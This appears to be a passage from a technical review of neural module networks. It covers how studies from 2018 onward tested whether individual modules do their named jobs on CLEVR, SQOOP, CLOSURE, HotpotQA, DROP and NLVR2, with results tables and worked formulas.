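CLEVR accuracy has been close to the maximum since 2018, so a high score no longer distinguishes one design from another. High scores also do not carry over to questions that people write. Johnson and colleagues collected questions about the same images from crowdworkers, and their system answered 66.6% of these correctly, even after further training on such questions. They had warned in their 2016 paper that accuracy on CLEVR was not an end in itself, since a hand-made system with knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well there and fail elsewhere.

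### What people could tell from the steps

Hu and colleagues noted that researchers often called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. They used workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare MAC with two versions of their own network, one trained with expert layouts and one without.

The first test used 200 examples from each network. Workers saw the words and image regions the network attended to at each step, along with its final answer, and rated how well they could understand what it was doing, from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear"). In the second test, workers saw the steps without the final answer and judged whether the network had answered correctly. This test used 100 successes and 100 failures from each network, so guessing would be right half the time.

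| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft layouts, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Soft layouts, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Workers found both module networks much clearer than MAC. This may be partly because MAC's display had 12 steps, more than the module networks used on average, and lacked module names such as "Find", which give a reader some idea of what each picture should show.

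Prediction was much harder. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and workers' accuracy was clearly above 50% only for the network trained without expert layouts. Workers shown this network predicted correctly about 125 times out of 200, compared with 113 for MAC and 109 for the other module network. These differences could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that module networks are more predictable than MAC.

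The network with the highest clarity rating had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the expert layouts without solving the problem that way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its steps would be plausible but not faithful. The data fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the intervals are so wide.

Hu and colleagues also saw a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since MAC was more accurate but less clear. The wider results don't support a general trade-off on CLEVR, because the most accurate system has the most explicit steps. Those steps required labelled objects and operations written specifically for the dataset.

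Neither test compared a module's output with the correct output for that step. In the collapsed run of the black-dogs example, a worker would see attention on two black dogs, might find the steps clear, and would correctly predict that the model would answer correctly, even though `find[dogs]` had missed the brown dog. Conversely, if every heatmap is right but the last module derives a wrong answer from them, the heatmaps would pass such a comparison, but people looking at them would have no sign of the failure.

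CLEVR lists the objects in each image, which allowed Mascharka and colleagues to make a limited check of the regions that `Attention` modules highlighted. They generated 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions and tested whether the centre of each highlighted region fell on an object the module should have selected. Precision is the share of highlighted regions that fell on a correct object, and recall is the share of correct objects that the module highlighted.

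| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With a penalty on attention | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| With the penalty and finer image features | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

Most of the original version's wrong regions were empty background. When only regions on objects were counted, its precision was 0.95, so the modules mostly highlighted the right objects and added noise around them. Mascharka and colleagues explain that later modules could ignore attention on the background because there was nothing there to describe, so the noise caused no errors in the answers for training to correct. The penalty slightly increased the training loss for all attention, which removed the noise where it served no purpose.

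The final figures are strong evidence that these `Attention` modules select what their names describe, at least on images like those in training. Tests with new combinations of shape and colour gave worse results, and the comparison did not cover `Relate`, `Same` or the modules that count. Between the first two versions, the precision of the masks more than doubled while answer accuracy fell by 0.2 points, so anyone judging by answers alone would have preferred the version whose masks were mostly wrong.

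## Whether training finds the intended division of labour, 2018 to 2022

Familiar questions are a weak test of how modules divide the work, because modules that have adapted to one another also answer them correctly. New combinations are a harder test, because a `find` that has come to rely on a particular `filter` after it should go wrong when a different module follows it. From 2018, researchers trained networks on some combinations of familiar words and tested them on others. They call success on such a test systematic generalisation.

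### New pairs of familiar letters

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) made the test as simple as possible. In its SQOOP task (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), each picture shows five letters or digits in random places, and a question such as "A left of B" has a yes-or-no answer. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both symbols in the question are always in the picture. When the answer is no, the picture also has another symbol to the right of A and another to the left of B, so finding only one of the two symbols in the question is not enough to answer it.

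In training, each left-hand symbol appears with only k different right-hand symbols. With k = 1, the training set contains 144 of the questions, each with about 7,000 pictures, and the test set contains the other 4,896. If A appears only with B, a network can treat the two as one pattern and never learn to handle either symbol alone.

The module networks had three modules of the same design, one for each word of the question. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two ways:

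```
tree    module[left of]( module[A](image), module[B](image) )
chain   module[left of]( module[B]( module[A](image) ) )
```

In the tree, the module for B receives only the image, so it gets no information about which other letter is in the question. In the chain, it receives the output of the module for A and has to pass on the locations of both letters.

The tree answered almost every new question correctly, even with k = 1. The chain did barely better than guessing, even with k = 18, although it learned the task easily when training covered all the pairs. The answers of five chains trained with k = 1 hardly matched on the new questions, so the chains seem to have been answering more or less at random. Among the networks without assigned modules, FiLM got 34.7% of the new questions wrong with k = 1. MAC got 13.7% wrong on average, but only about 0.5% in 3 of its 15 runs. In those 3 runs,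 one of MAC's cells attended mainly to X and another mainly to Y, so a network can sometimes find this division of labour without being given it.

This is the best result for module networks. Given the right layout, they learned from 144 questions how to answer thousands of others, while general-purpose networks mostly failed to. Much of that success came from the layout, though, because the chain used the same modules and did worse.

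The letters that a question didn't mention also helped the modules handle new pairs. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, removed these three letters from each picture, so that each letter appeared with only one other letter in training. They still supplied the tree, but accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 84% when all the modules shared most of their weights, and from 99.96% to 88.5% when each had its own. The tree doesn't pass a module the question's other letter, but the module still receives the whole picture, so it can presumably learn to use one letter as a clue to the other.

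### When the layout has to be learned

A designer who knows that the tree is right has already solved part of the problem. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore let a network choose between the layouts. It computed its answer as a weighted average,

`p(yes) = p(tree) · p(yes | tree) + p(chain) · p(yes | chain)`

and training adjusted the weights together with the modules. The table gives the average error on new pairs and the final value of p(tree), over five runs for each starting value.

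| Modules | p(tree) at the start | Error, k = 1 | p(tree) at the end | Error, k = 18 | p(tree) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate weights | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| shared weights | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The starting weight on the correct layout mattered most. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 0.1 is generous, because the number of possible layouts in a realistic task grows exponentially and the correct one would rarely start with that much.

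The training objective may explain why the starting point matters so much. As with a parser's competing programs, the push towards the tree equals the tree's share of the total probability of the right answer, minus p(tree). Suppose p(tree) is 0.5, and the right answer has a probability of 0.9 under the tree and 0.6 under the chain. The tree's share is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, so the push is 0.1 in its favour. Once both layouts give the right answers to the training questions a probability of 0.99, the share is 0.5 and the push is zero. The training data then no longer favours the tree, even though the chain will fail on new pairs. If the chain starts with 90% of the weight, most of the early corrections train the modules to work in a chain.

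In one row of the table, with separate weights, k = 1 and a start of 0.5, the network made only 1.6% errors but never settled on a layout, and nearly half the mixture's weight lay on the chain. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts separately and found that the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%, which is close to guessing. The average usually came out right because the tree was confident. If the tree gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and the chain gives it 0.30, an equal mixture still gives it 0.64.

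### When the words have to be assigned

In another experiment the tree was fixed, but each module had to learn which of the three words to attend to. With k = 1 the average error was 27.2%, and it varied widely between runs. With k = 2, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect and the tenth got 26% wrong. With k = 18 every run succeeded. MAC succeeded in only one run out of ten at k = 2, so a module network with part of its structure supplied still had an advantage there.

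Bahdanau and colleagues also measured how cleanly the networks had assigned the words:

`κ = min over X and Y of ( max over the two object modules of α(word) / (1 − α(R)) )`

Here α is the weight a module gives to a word, and dividing by 1 − α(R) excludes the weight given to the relation, R. κ is 1 if each letter has a module that gives it all the remaining weight, and 0 if both modules give no weight to one of the letters. Suppose one module gives X, Y and R weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. X's largest share is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and Y's is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, so κ is the smaller of the two, 0.71.

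With k = 1, the runs that generalised well had high κ. With k = 2, many runs did well with κ around 0.6, meaning that a module meant for one letter gave about 40% of its attention to the other. The modules could therefore divide the work less cleanly when training covered more pairs. In typical successful runs, the object modules also attended to the relation word. Describing the modules as "find A" and "find B" would thus be partly wrong, even for networks that answered correctly.

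### Correct programs with unfamiliar neighbours

While SQOOP keeps the layout the same and changes the words, *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changes which operations occur together. CLEVR uses matching phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" only in certain kinds of question. *CLOSURE* takes networks trained on those questions and tests them on new ones that use the phrases elsewhere, such as a question asking for the number of "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object".

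The table gives accuracy in per cent. Both module networks received the correct program for each question. "Large outputs" refers to the 2017 network of Johnson and colleagues, whose identical modules pass each other 25,088 numbers. "Vector outputs" refers to a replacement that Bahdanau and colleagues designed.

| Where the matching phrase appears | MAC | Yi and colleagues | Modules, large outputs | Modules, vector outputs |
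|---|---|---|---|---|
| around a phrase about position | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| inside a phrase about position | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| in a comparison | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| in a comparison, with a phrase about position | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| joined by "and" to a phrase about position | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| after "or" | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| after "or", with a phrase about position | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

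The system of Yi and colleagues runs its programs as ordinary code, so its low scores come from not having learned to translate these sentences into programs. Extra training on 36 examples of each kind of question, with their programs, raised its score to 100% on every kind. When the 36 examples came with answers only, its score on the "and" questions stayed at 51.2%, because it gave the right programs such a low probability that its search never reached them.

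The modules with large outputs are the more troubling case. They had the right program and had all been trained, and only the combinations were new, yet they answered 44.8% of the simpler "or" questions correctly. MAC, which had no program, did much better. Modules were supposed to be freely recombinable, but these had evidently adapted to the modules they were connected to in training.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules could pass too much information to each other. Their replacement keeps only the highest value of each feature across the picture, and further tests suggested that this step was the main reason for the improvement. It also makes the modules harder to inspect, because the output no longer has positions and cannot be shown as a heatmap.

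Bahdanau and colleagues leave open why modules with large outputs did so well on SQOOP and so badly here. One possibility is that learning to handle a new word in a familiar layout is easier than learning to work with a new module.

### How finely to divide the work

Designers also have to decide how much each module should do. D'Amario and colleagues compared networks that used one module for all tasks, one per group of related tasks (such as all the colours) or one per task. They varied this separately for the image encoder (which extracts the visual features), the intermediate modules and the final classifier, and always used correct layouts.

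The pictures showed handwritten digits in different colours, sizes and lighting, with 450 possible combinations. All the networks were close to 100% accurate on combinations they had trained on. On new ones, networks with a single module for everything did worst and those with modules for groups did best, and in some cases designs differed by about 15 points. Ten times as many training examples did not raise accuracy on new combinations, so the smaller modules' errors were not simply due to too little data.

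Dividing the image encoder helped most, and earlier module networks had rarely done it. When all modules share one encoder, information about shape and colour can mix before any named module runs. D'Amario and colleagues tried separate encoders on a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Accuracy on the swapped colours rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The gain also depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions that ask for a shape but fell from 89% to 79% on questions that compare two shapes.

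Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, report that a network with no named modules, which learns from answers alone, beat the previous best result on this test by 1.5%. During training, they alter individual concepts and require the network's answer to change accordingly.

### Networks that learn the same function twice

Module networks are built to reuse each module in many layouts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) examined whether ordinary networks reuse functions without being designed to do so, by looking for the weights that each function needs.

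They first train a network and freeze its weights. Then they choose a function, such as addition, and learn a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, keeping it or removing it. Each weight i has a score l(i), and the probability of keeping it rises with the score. Training minimises

`loss on the chosen function + α · Σ l(i)`

The second term lowers every score, so a weight is kept only if removing it would harm the chosen function. The constant α sets how strongly the term lowers the scores. The remaining weights form a small network that still performs the function.

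In one task, a network received four numbers a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two additions used separate inputs and outputs. A recurrent network learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. With only the weights needed for a + b, it got 100% of those sums right and 1% of the c + d sums, the rate expected from guessing. With those weights removed and the rest kept, it got 2% of the a + b sums right and 100% of the c + d sums.

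When a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, it used largely separate weights in its middle layers for the two operations. Ordinary networks thus separated different functions to some extent, but they did not reuse a function needed in two places. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks have difficulty learning to route data from different places to a single set of weights. This supports the case for module networks, since a layout that uses the same `find` in every question does that routing, but it doesn't establish what `find` learns.

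They also studied a task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained the network on all kinds of command, then learned a mask on only some of them, which were still enough to infer every rule. When they tested the weights the mask kept on the combinations they had left out, accuracy dropped sharply. The network had been using special weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules covered them all, and its high accuracy on ordinary test questions did not reveal this.

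### Tasks whose correct division is known

In most of these experiments nobody could say exactly what the ideal division was. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made up tasks for which they could. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and the label c of a rule, and has to compute

`y = α(c) · x1 + β(c) · x2`

where each rule has its own α and β. There are as many modules as rules, so ideally each module takes one. The network's output is `Σ p(m) · y(m)`, the average of the modules' answers weighted by how active each module is.

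They compared four designs. The first was a single network without modules. In the second, each module computed its own activity from all the inputs. The third based the activity on the rule's label alone, so the numbers could not affect it. The fourth switched on the correct module for every example, which guaranteed perfect specialisation.

Collapse and specialisation show how far training got. Collapse means that some modules go unused while others cover several rules. It can be measured from the least used module as `1 − R · min p(m)`, where R is the number of rules and p(m) is the module's average activity. With four rules, module activities of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5 give 1, the worst possible value, while four activities of 0.25 give 0. Specialisation is measured by how close the modules come to a one-to-one match with the rules, regardless of which module handles which rule. A module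 called `count` has to meet a stricter standard, since it must do the job its name describes.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The design with perfect specialisation did best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest with many rules. Networks that had to learn the division usually beat the single network, but often only by a small margin. They were capable of a perfect division, but training on answers did not produce it. Their modules collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Basing module activity on the rule's label alone helped only slightly.

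A neural module network with a supplied layout resembles the design with perfect specialisation, because the layout determines which module runs. But in the simplest of these tasks the chosen module produces the whole answer, whereas in a layout of several modules one module can do part of another's work. This is why the CLOSURE modules could fail even when every program was correct.

Learning the division of labour was still difficult in 2026. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, tested a new modular design on SQOOP without supplying a layout. With k = 1 it answered 72.9% of the new questions correctly, 5.1 points more than the next best network they trained. They did not include MAC, which had averaged 86.3% in 2018, or a module network with the tree supplied, which had scored close to 100%. Accuracy fell to chance when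 they exchanged the parts of the picture that the trained modules held, so the modules were not interchangeable. Willems and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show what any module computes.

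## Measuring what each module does, 2019 to 2020

On synthetic images, Mascharka and colleagues could compare the outputs of one type of module with the correct ones. Researchers who began building module networks for ordinary text in 2019 had no record of correct intermediate results, so they judged their modules mainly by answers, layouts and a few printed examples.

### Two-step questions about Wikipedia

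Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built a module network for HotpotQA, a set of questions that people wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the system receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. One question asks for the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Its layout is `Relocate(Find())`, in which `Find` should locate the actress, Shirley Temple, and `Relocate` should move from her to the position. Comparison questions, such as whether two men have the same nationality, use `Compare(Find(), Find())`.

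The network mixes its modules by weighted averages, as the 2018 network of Hu and colleagues does, but Jiang and Bansal redesigned the modules for text. It reached an F1 of 62.7, which for written answers measures word overlap with the correct answer. A network that answers in one step reached 55.8, and the 2018 network with its image modules reached 39.9. Part of the gain came from module-output supervision, which trained the first `Find` to pick out the entity that links the two paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal took this entity to be the one that is the title of one paragraph and also appears in the other. Without this supervision, F1 fell to 57.2.

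Jiang and Bansal described their network as highly interpretable, partly because its layouts matched those that experts would choose for up to 99.9% of the questions that lead from one paragraph to another and 68.6% of yes/no comparisons. The yes/no figure rose to 96.9% when BERT supplied the word vectors. A matching layout shows which modules ran and in what order, but not what each module did, and they gave a few examples of the latter. Their `Find` module also receives more than its step requires, because it gets the vectors for all the other words in the question as well as a vector that summarises its own part. The first `Find` can therefore use "government position", which belongs to the second step.

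Many of the questions make this easy. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses the Corliss Archer question as one example. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs supplied with it has a government position, so a system can find the position without knowing who was in the film.

To see how common this was, Min and colleagues built a network that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine facts from two. It takes its answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.1, within three points of the best systems of the time. People also did almost as well without one of the two paragraphs meant to be necessary. On 200 questions that lead from one paragraph to another, they scored 82.1, compared with 87.4 for people who saw all ten paragraphs.

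Of 100 such questions that Min and colleagues examined by hand, only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the other paragraphs contained nothing else of the kind the question asked for, as in the Corliss Archer example. Another 26 included a condition that the reader could ignore, 8 asked for a single fact, and 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Nearly half needed both, and on those the single-paragraph network did little better than chance.

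Jiang and Bansal tested their network on paragraphs designed to block such shortcuts. Its share of exactly correct answers fell from 50.1% to 44.7%, while the one-step network's fell from 43.1% to 34.0%, so the module network seems to rely less on shortcuts. But misleading paragraphs don't necessarily force a system to take two steps. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph network dropped to 46.8 on misleading paragraphs they made themselves, then recovered to 60.1 after training on similar ones. A network that answers correctly despite the misleading paragraphs may still not have picked out Shirley Temple in its first `Find`.

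### Football reports and a penalty on distance

Gupta and colleagues built their text modules for DROP, a collection of passages with questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Many of the passages are reports of American football games. They used only about a quarter of DROP, the part their modules could handle. Each module returns weights over the words, numbers or dates in the passage, and these weights add up to 1.

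The core of `find-max-num` is a fixed formula. It takes the weights that earlier steps have given to the numbers in the passage and computes how likely each number is to be the largest of three drawn at random according to those weights:

`P(n is the largest) = p(x ≤ n)³ − p(x < n)³`

Suppose a report mentions field goals of 20, 30 and 40 yards, and the question asks for the length of the longest. If `find` marks all three equally, `find-max-num` gives the 40-yard goal a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. If `find` marks only the 40-yard goal, the probability is 1. Training on answers therefore pushes `find` toward marking only that goal, even though `find-max-num` works as intended. Gupta and colleagues describe the same bias for questions about the shortest goal, where the network gets feedback only on that goal's length.

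The problem gets worse when the parser and the modules learn together. Suppose the parser translates a question about who kicked the longest field goal as `relocate(find())`, with no step for "longest". Training then adjusts these two modules until they produce the right name anyway. The next time the parser produces this wrong program, it gives the right answer, so the parser learns to prefer it.

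In early experiments, the modules that look for numbers, dates and names often attended to words far from the event in question. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this:

`penalty = −Σ(i) log( Σ(j near i) A(i, j) )`

A(i, j) is the weight that `find-num` gives to number j when it starts from word i, and "near" means within ten words. A word adds nothing to the penalty if all its weight falls on nearby numbers, and 0.69 if only half does. The penalty needs no annotation, but it doesn't distinguish the correct number from other nearby ones.

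It raised F1 from 57.3 to 73.1 with a recurrent network as the encoder, and the version with BERT did not train successfully without it. Gupta and colleagues also used hand-written patterns to supply programs for 10% of the training questions and correct module outputs, in the form of numbers or dates, for 5%. For a question about the longest touchdown, they assumed that the number closest to each mention of "touchdown" was its length. Training on these module outputs raised F1 by only about one point.

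The finished BERT version scored 77.4, slightly above the 76.5 of MTMSN, a network without modules. On counting questions it scored 55.7, below MTMSN's 61.6. Gupta and colleagues think this is partly because a correct total doesn't show which items belong in it. They printed the outputs for five questions as evidence that the modules worked as intended.

### Looking inside the steps on synthetic images

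Liu and colleagues had already published a more systematic check, *CLEVR-Ref+*, in January 2019. They replaced the questions about CLEVR-style images with descriptions such as "The big blue sphere", and the system has to mark the pixels of whatever the description refers to. They used the modules from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 network, which are all built the same way, and added a final module, `Segment`, that turns the last features into a mask.

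All the modules produce output in the same format, so attaching the trained `Segment` after any step shows what that step selected. The correct mask for each step was also known, because software had generated the images. Liu and colleagues compared masks by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

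With correct programs, the final masks scored 0.82 on average, and most intermediate masks were about as good. The exception was `Unique`, which should pass on the single object it receives. The score fell by 0.66 on average after this module, and the mask often seemed to cover everything except the object. The mask was right again after the next step. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use `Unique` to prepare for `Relate` and `Same`, the only modules that can follow it.

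The other modules' good results are probably due in part to the task. The answer here is a mask, which gives the network feedback on every part of the image, far more than a "True" or "False" answer would. Descriptions can also end with many different modules, but never with `Unique`, so training never required `Unique` to produce output that `Segment` could use.

### Comparing module outputs with annotations

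Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness on photographs and text by having annotators mark what each step should return. In the 2018 human study, people had instead rated how clear the steps looked.

For photographs, they used NLVR2, in which a system judges whether a sentence about two pictures is true. They gave the network the correct program for each sentence and the words each module should attend to, so errors in translating sentences into programs could not affect the result. An object detector proposed 36 boxes per picture, and each module gave every box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that `find`, `filter`, `relocate` and `with-relation` (which keeps objects that stand in a certain relation to others) should return.

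A proposed box counts as a match for an annotated one if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. The scores are

`precision = selected boxes that match an annotated box / all selected boxes`

`recall = annotated boxes that a selected box matches / all annotated boxes`

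`F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)`

Suppose a picture shows two llamas, and `find[llamas]` selects three boxes, two around the same llama and one around a fence. Precision is 2/3, because two of the three boxes match a llama. Recall is 1/2, because the module found one of the two llamas. F1 is 0.57.

In the table, "no modules" is LXMERT, a pretrained network for images and text that also supplies the features for the module networks. The attainable score is the best any module could achieve with the detector's boxes.

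| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | | | | | |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| `count` adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| `count` allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| … and words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
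| … and pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| … and both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Attainable | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The network with the flexible `count` was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. This was much lower than their average precision and recall, both 0.39, because the two were seldom high on the same example. A module that selects nearly every box has high recall and low precision, and one that selects very few can have the reverse. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, precision was 0.07, so about 93 of every 100 boxes that the modules selected matched nothing they should have returned.

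Text needs a different score because the modules spread weight over words. For 215 DROP questions, annotators marked the phrases that each module should select, and the score is

`score = −Σ(phrases) log( total weight on the phrase )`

Lower scores are better. If a passage mentions three field goals and `find` gives each a third of its weight, the score is 3 · log 3, or 3.3. If it gives the longest 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the score is 9.2. The lowest possible score rises with the number of phrases to mark, so even a perfect `find` scores above 0 when there are several. Scores for different modules can't be compared directly, and Subramanian and colleagues don't report the lowest attainable score for text.

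### How the work moved between modules

The flexible `count` receives the visual features of the boxes, weighted by the probabilities from earlier steps, and passes them through two small networks. Because those features contain information about what each box shows, `count` can pick out the relevant objects itself, and when an answer is wrong, training can correct `count` and leave `find` unchanged. In one published example, the network correctly counted three objects although `find` had given most boxes meaningless probabilities.

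The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities and has no learned parameters. If the total is 5 and should be 3, training can correct it only by changing what the earlier modules return. This raised the faithfulness score from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by almost three points. Adding also counts an object twice if it has two overlapping boxes, and 20 irrelevant boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. A third design uses fewer than 300 learned parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy with no loss of faithfulness.

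A module can also take over another module's work when its word vectors carry information from the rest of the sentence. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture. The sentence also contained the word "eating", and Subramanian and colleagues think the vector for "llamas" carried that information, so `find` looked for eating llamas and found none. Before LXMERT processed the sentence, they blanked out every word the module was not supposed to use. With this change, `find` selected the llamas. Faithfulness rose to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 67.3%.

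They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on GQA, a different collection of questions about photographs whose objects already had annotated boxes. For questions like "Are there any red cars?", they could train the modules directly on which boxes to select. This raised faithfulness to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. The two remedies added 0.05 and 0.08 separately, but 0.19 together. Perhaps a `find` module trained to recognise cars continues to do just that only if it has no access to the rest of the sentence.

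The final network had a faithfulness score of 0.47 and an accuracy of 68.7%. It was 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible version, but its modules matched the annotations much more often. Its faithfulness score was still only about half the maximum possible with the boxes. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* describes a trade-off in which designers have to either limit what the modules can learn or pay for more annotation.

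### Catch-all and missing modules in text

For text, Subramanian and colleagues trained several versions of Gupta and colleagues' network. This time the network had to write its own programs to answer questions, but the researchers gave it correct programs when they measured faithfulness.

| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) | `find` alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program supervision, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
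| No program supervision, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Program supervision, no module-output supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Program supervision, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Program and module-output supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

`extract-answer` is the catch-all module that reads an answer straight from the passage. It helps with questions that no combination of the other modules can express, but whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training from that question and the encoder learns to work out answers internally. Removing the module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Gupta and colleagues had warned about this in 2019, adding that without correct programs, it would be hard to train a network to use its readable modules when a shortcut was available.

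The same 2019 paper also explained why missing operations do harm. If no module can do what a question requires, training still adjusts the available modules to produce the answer, which makes them worse at their own operations. For example, `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` should return the longest touchdown. Without `find-max-num`, `find[touchdown]` has to return the longest one by itself. A network that Subramanian and colleagues trained without sorting modules marked a 3-yard touchdown run but missed a 2-yard one.

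They write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" without the sorting and comparison modules. Lower scores are better, so 8.4 is worse than the 6.5 of the full network with module-output supervision, but better than the 11.2 of the network without that supervision. The result therefore supports their argument only if the network without sorting and comparison modules was also trained with module-output supervision. That seems likely, because they label only the 11.2 network as lacking it, but they do not say so.

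Module-output supervision was the most effective remedy for text. It lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5, and F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. It covered only `find-num` and `find-date`, but `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, probably because `find-num` can hardly return the lengths of all the touchdowns unless `find` has marked them all. Answer scores alone would have made the supervision look almost useless, as the one-point gain in 2019 had done.

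### Whether faithful modules generalise better

If each module does its own job, the network should handle new combinations of modules better. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained on short programs and tested on longer ones, trained with at most one `filter` and tested with two or more, and trained with `filter` and `with-relation` in separate programs and tested with both together. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Surprisingly, this contrasts with the CLOSURE experiments, where limiting what modules could pass to each other helped them work in new combinations.

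On DROP the result was the opposite. The training questions required maximum and greater-than operations, and the test questions required minimum and less-than. With correct programs supplied, supervising module outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. A possible reason is that, with the field goals of 20, 30 and 40 yards, a `find` that marks only the longest goal gets every training question right but leaves `find-min-num` with only the 40-yard goal when a test question asks for the shortest.

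This doesn't prove that faithfulness caused the improvement, because the supervised network also had more information to learn from. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, tried a method that needs no annotated outputs. They paired questions about the same passage that share a step. For example, a question about the number of field goals and one about the shortest field goal both need `find[field goal]`. During training, they penalised any difference between the two outputs p and q:

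`penalty = Σ p · log(p/q) + Σ q · log(q/p)`

Suppose a passage has two field goals. If `find` gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for one question but 0.9 and 0.1 for the other, the penalty is 0.88. The penalty is 0 if the outputs are identical. The researchers could also make up questions such as "What were the field goals?" without knowing the answers, because only the outputs of `find` had to agree.

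Before this change, `find` returned only the longest or shortest field goal when the question asked for it. The penalty improved the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 46.3 to 13.0 and raised answer F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. These faithfulness scores cannot be compared with the 2020 scores of 11.2 and 6.5 because the modules and the selection of questions were different. Performance also improved on programs whose form had not appeared in training. On one set of complicated arithmetic questions, F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2, though the test sets were small.

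The penalty's effect depended on which questions were paired. In an experiment with only maximum, minimum and counting questions, the score without the penalty was 110.4. Pairing the maximum and counting questions with made-up ones barely helped, lowering the score to 99.2, because `find` could return the longest field goal for both a maximum question and its made-up partner. When the minimum questions were also paired, the score fell to 25.9 and F1 on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8. Returning the longest goal no longer worked because the same made-up question also had to agree with one about the shortest.

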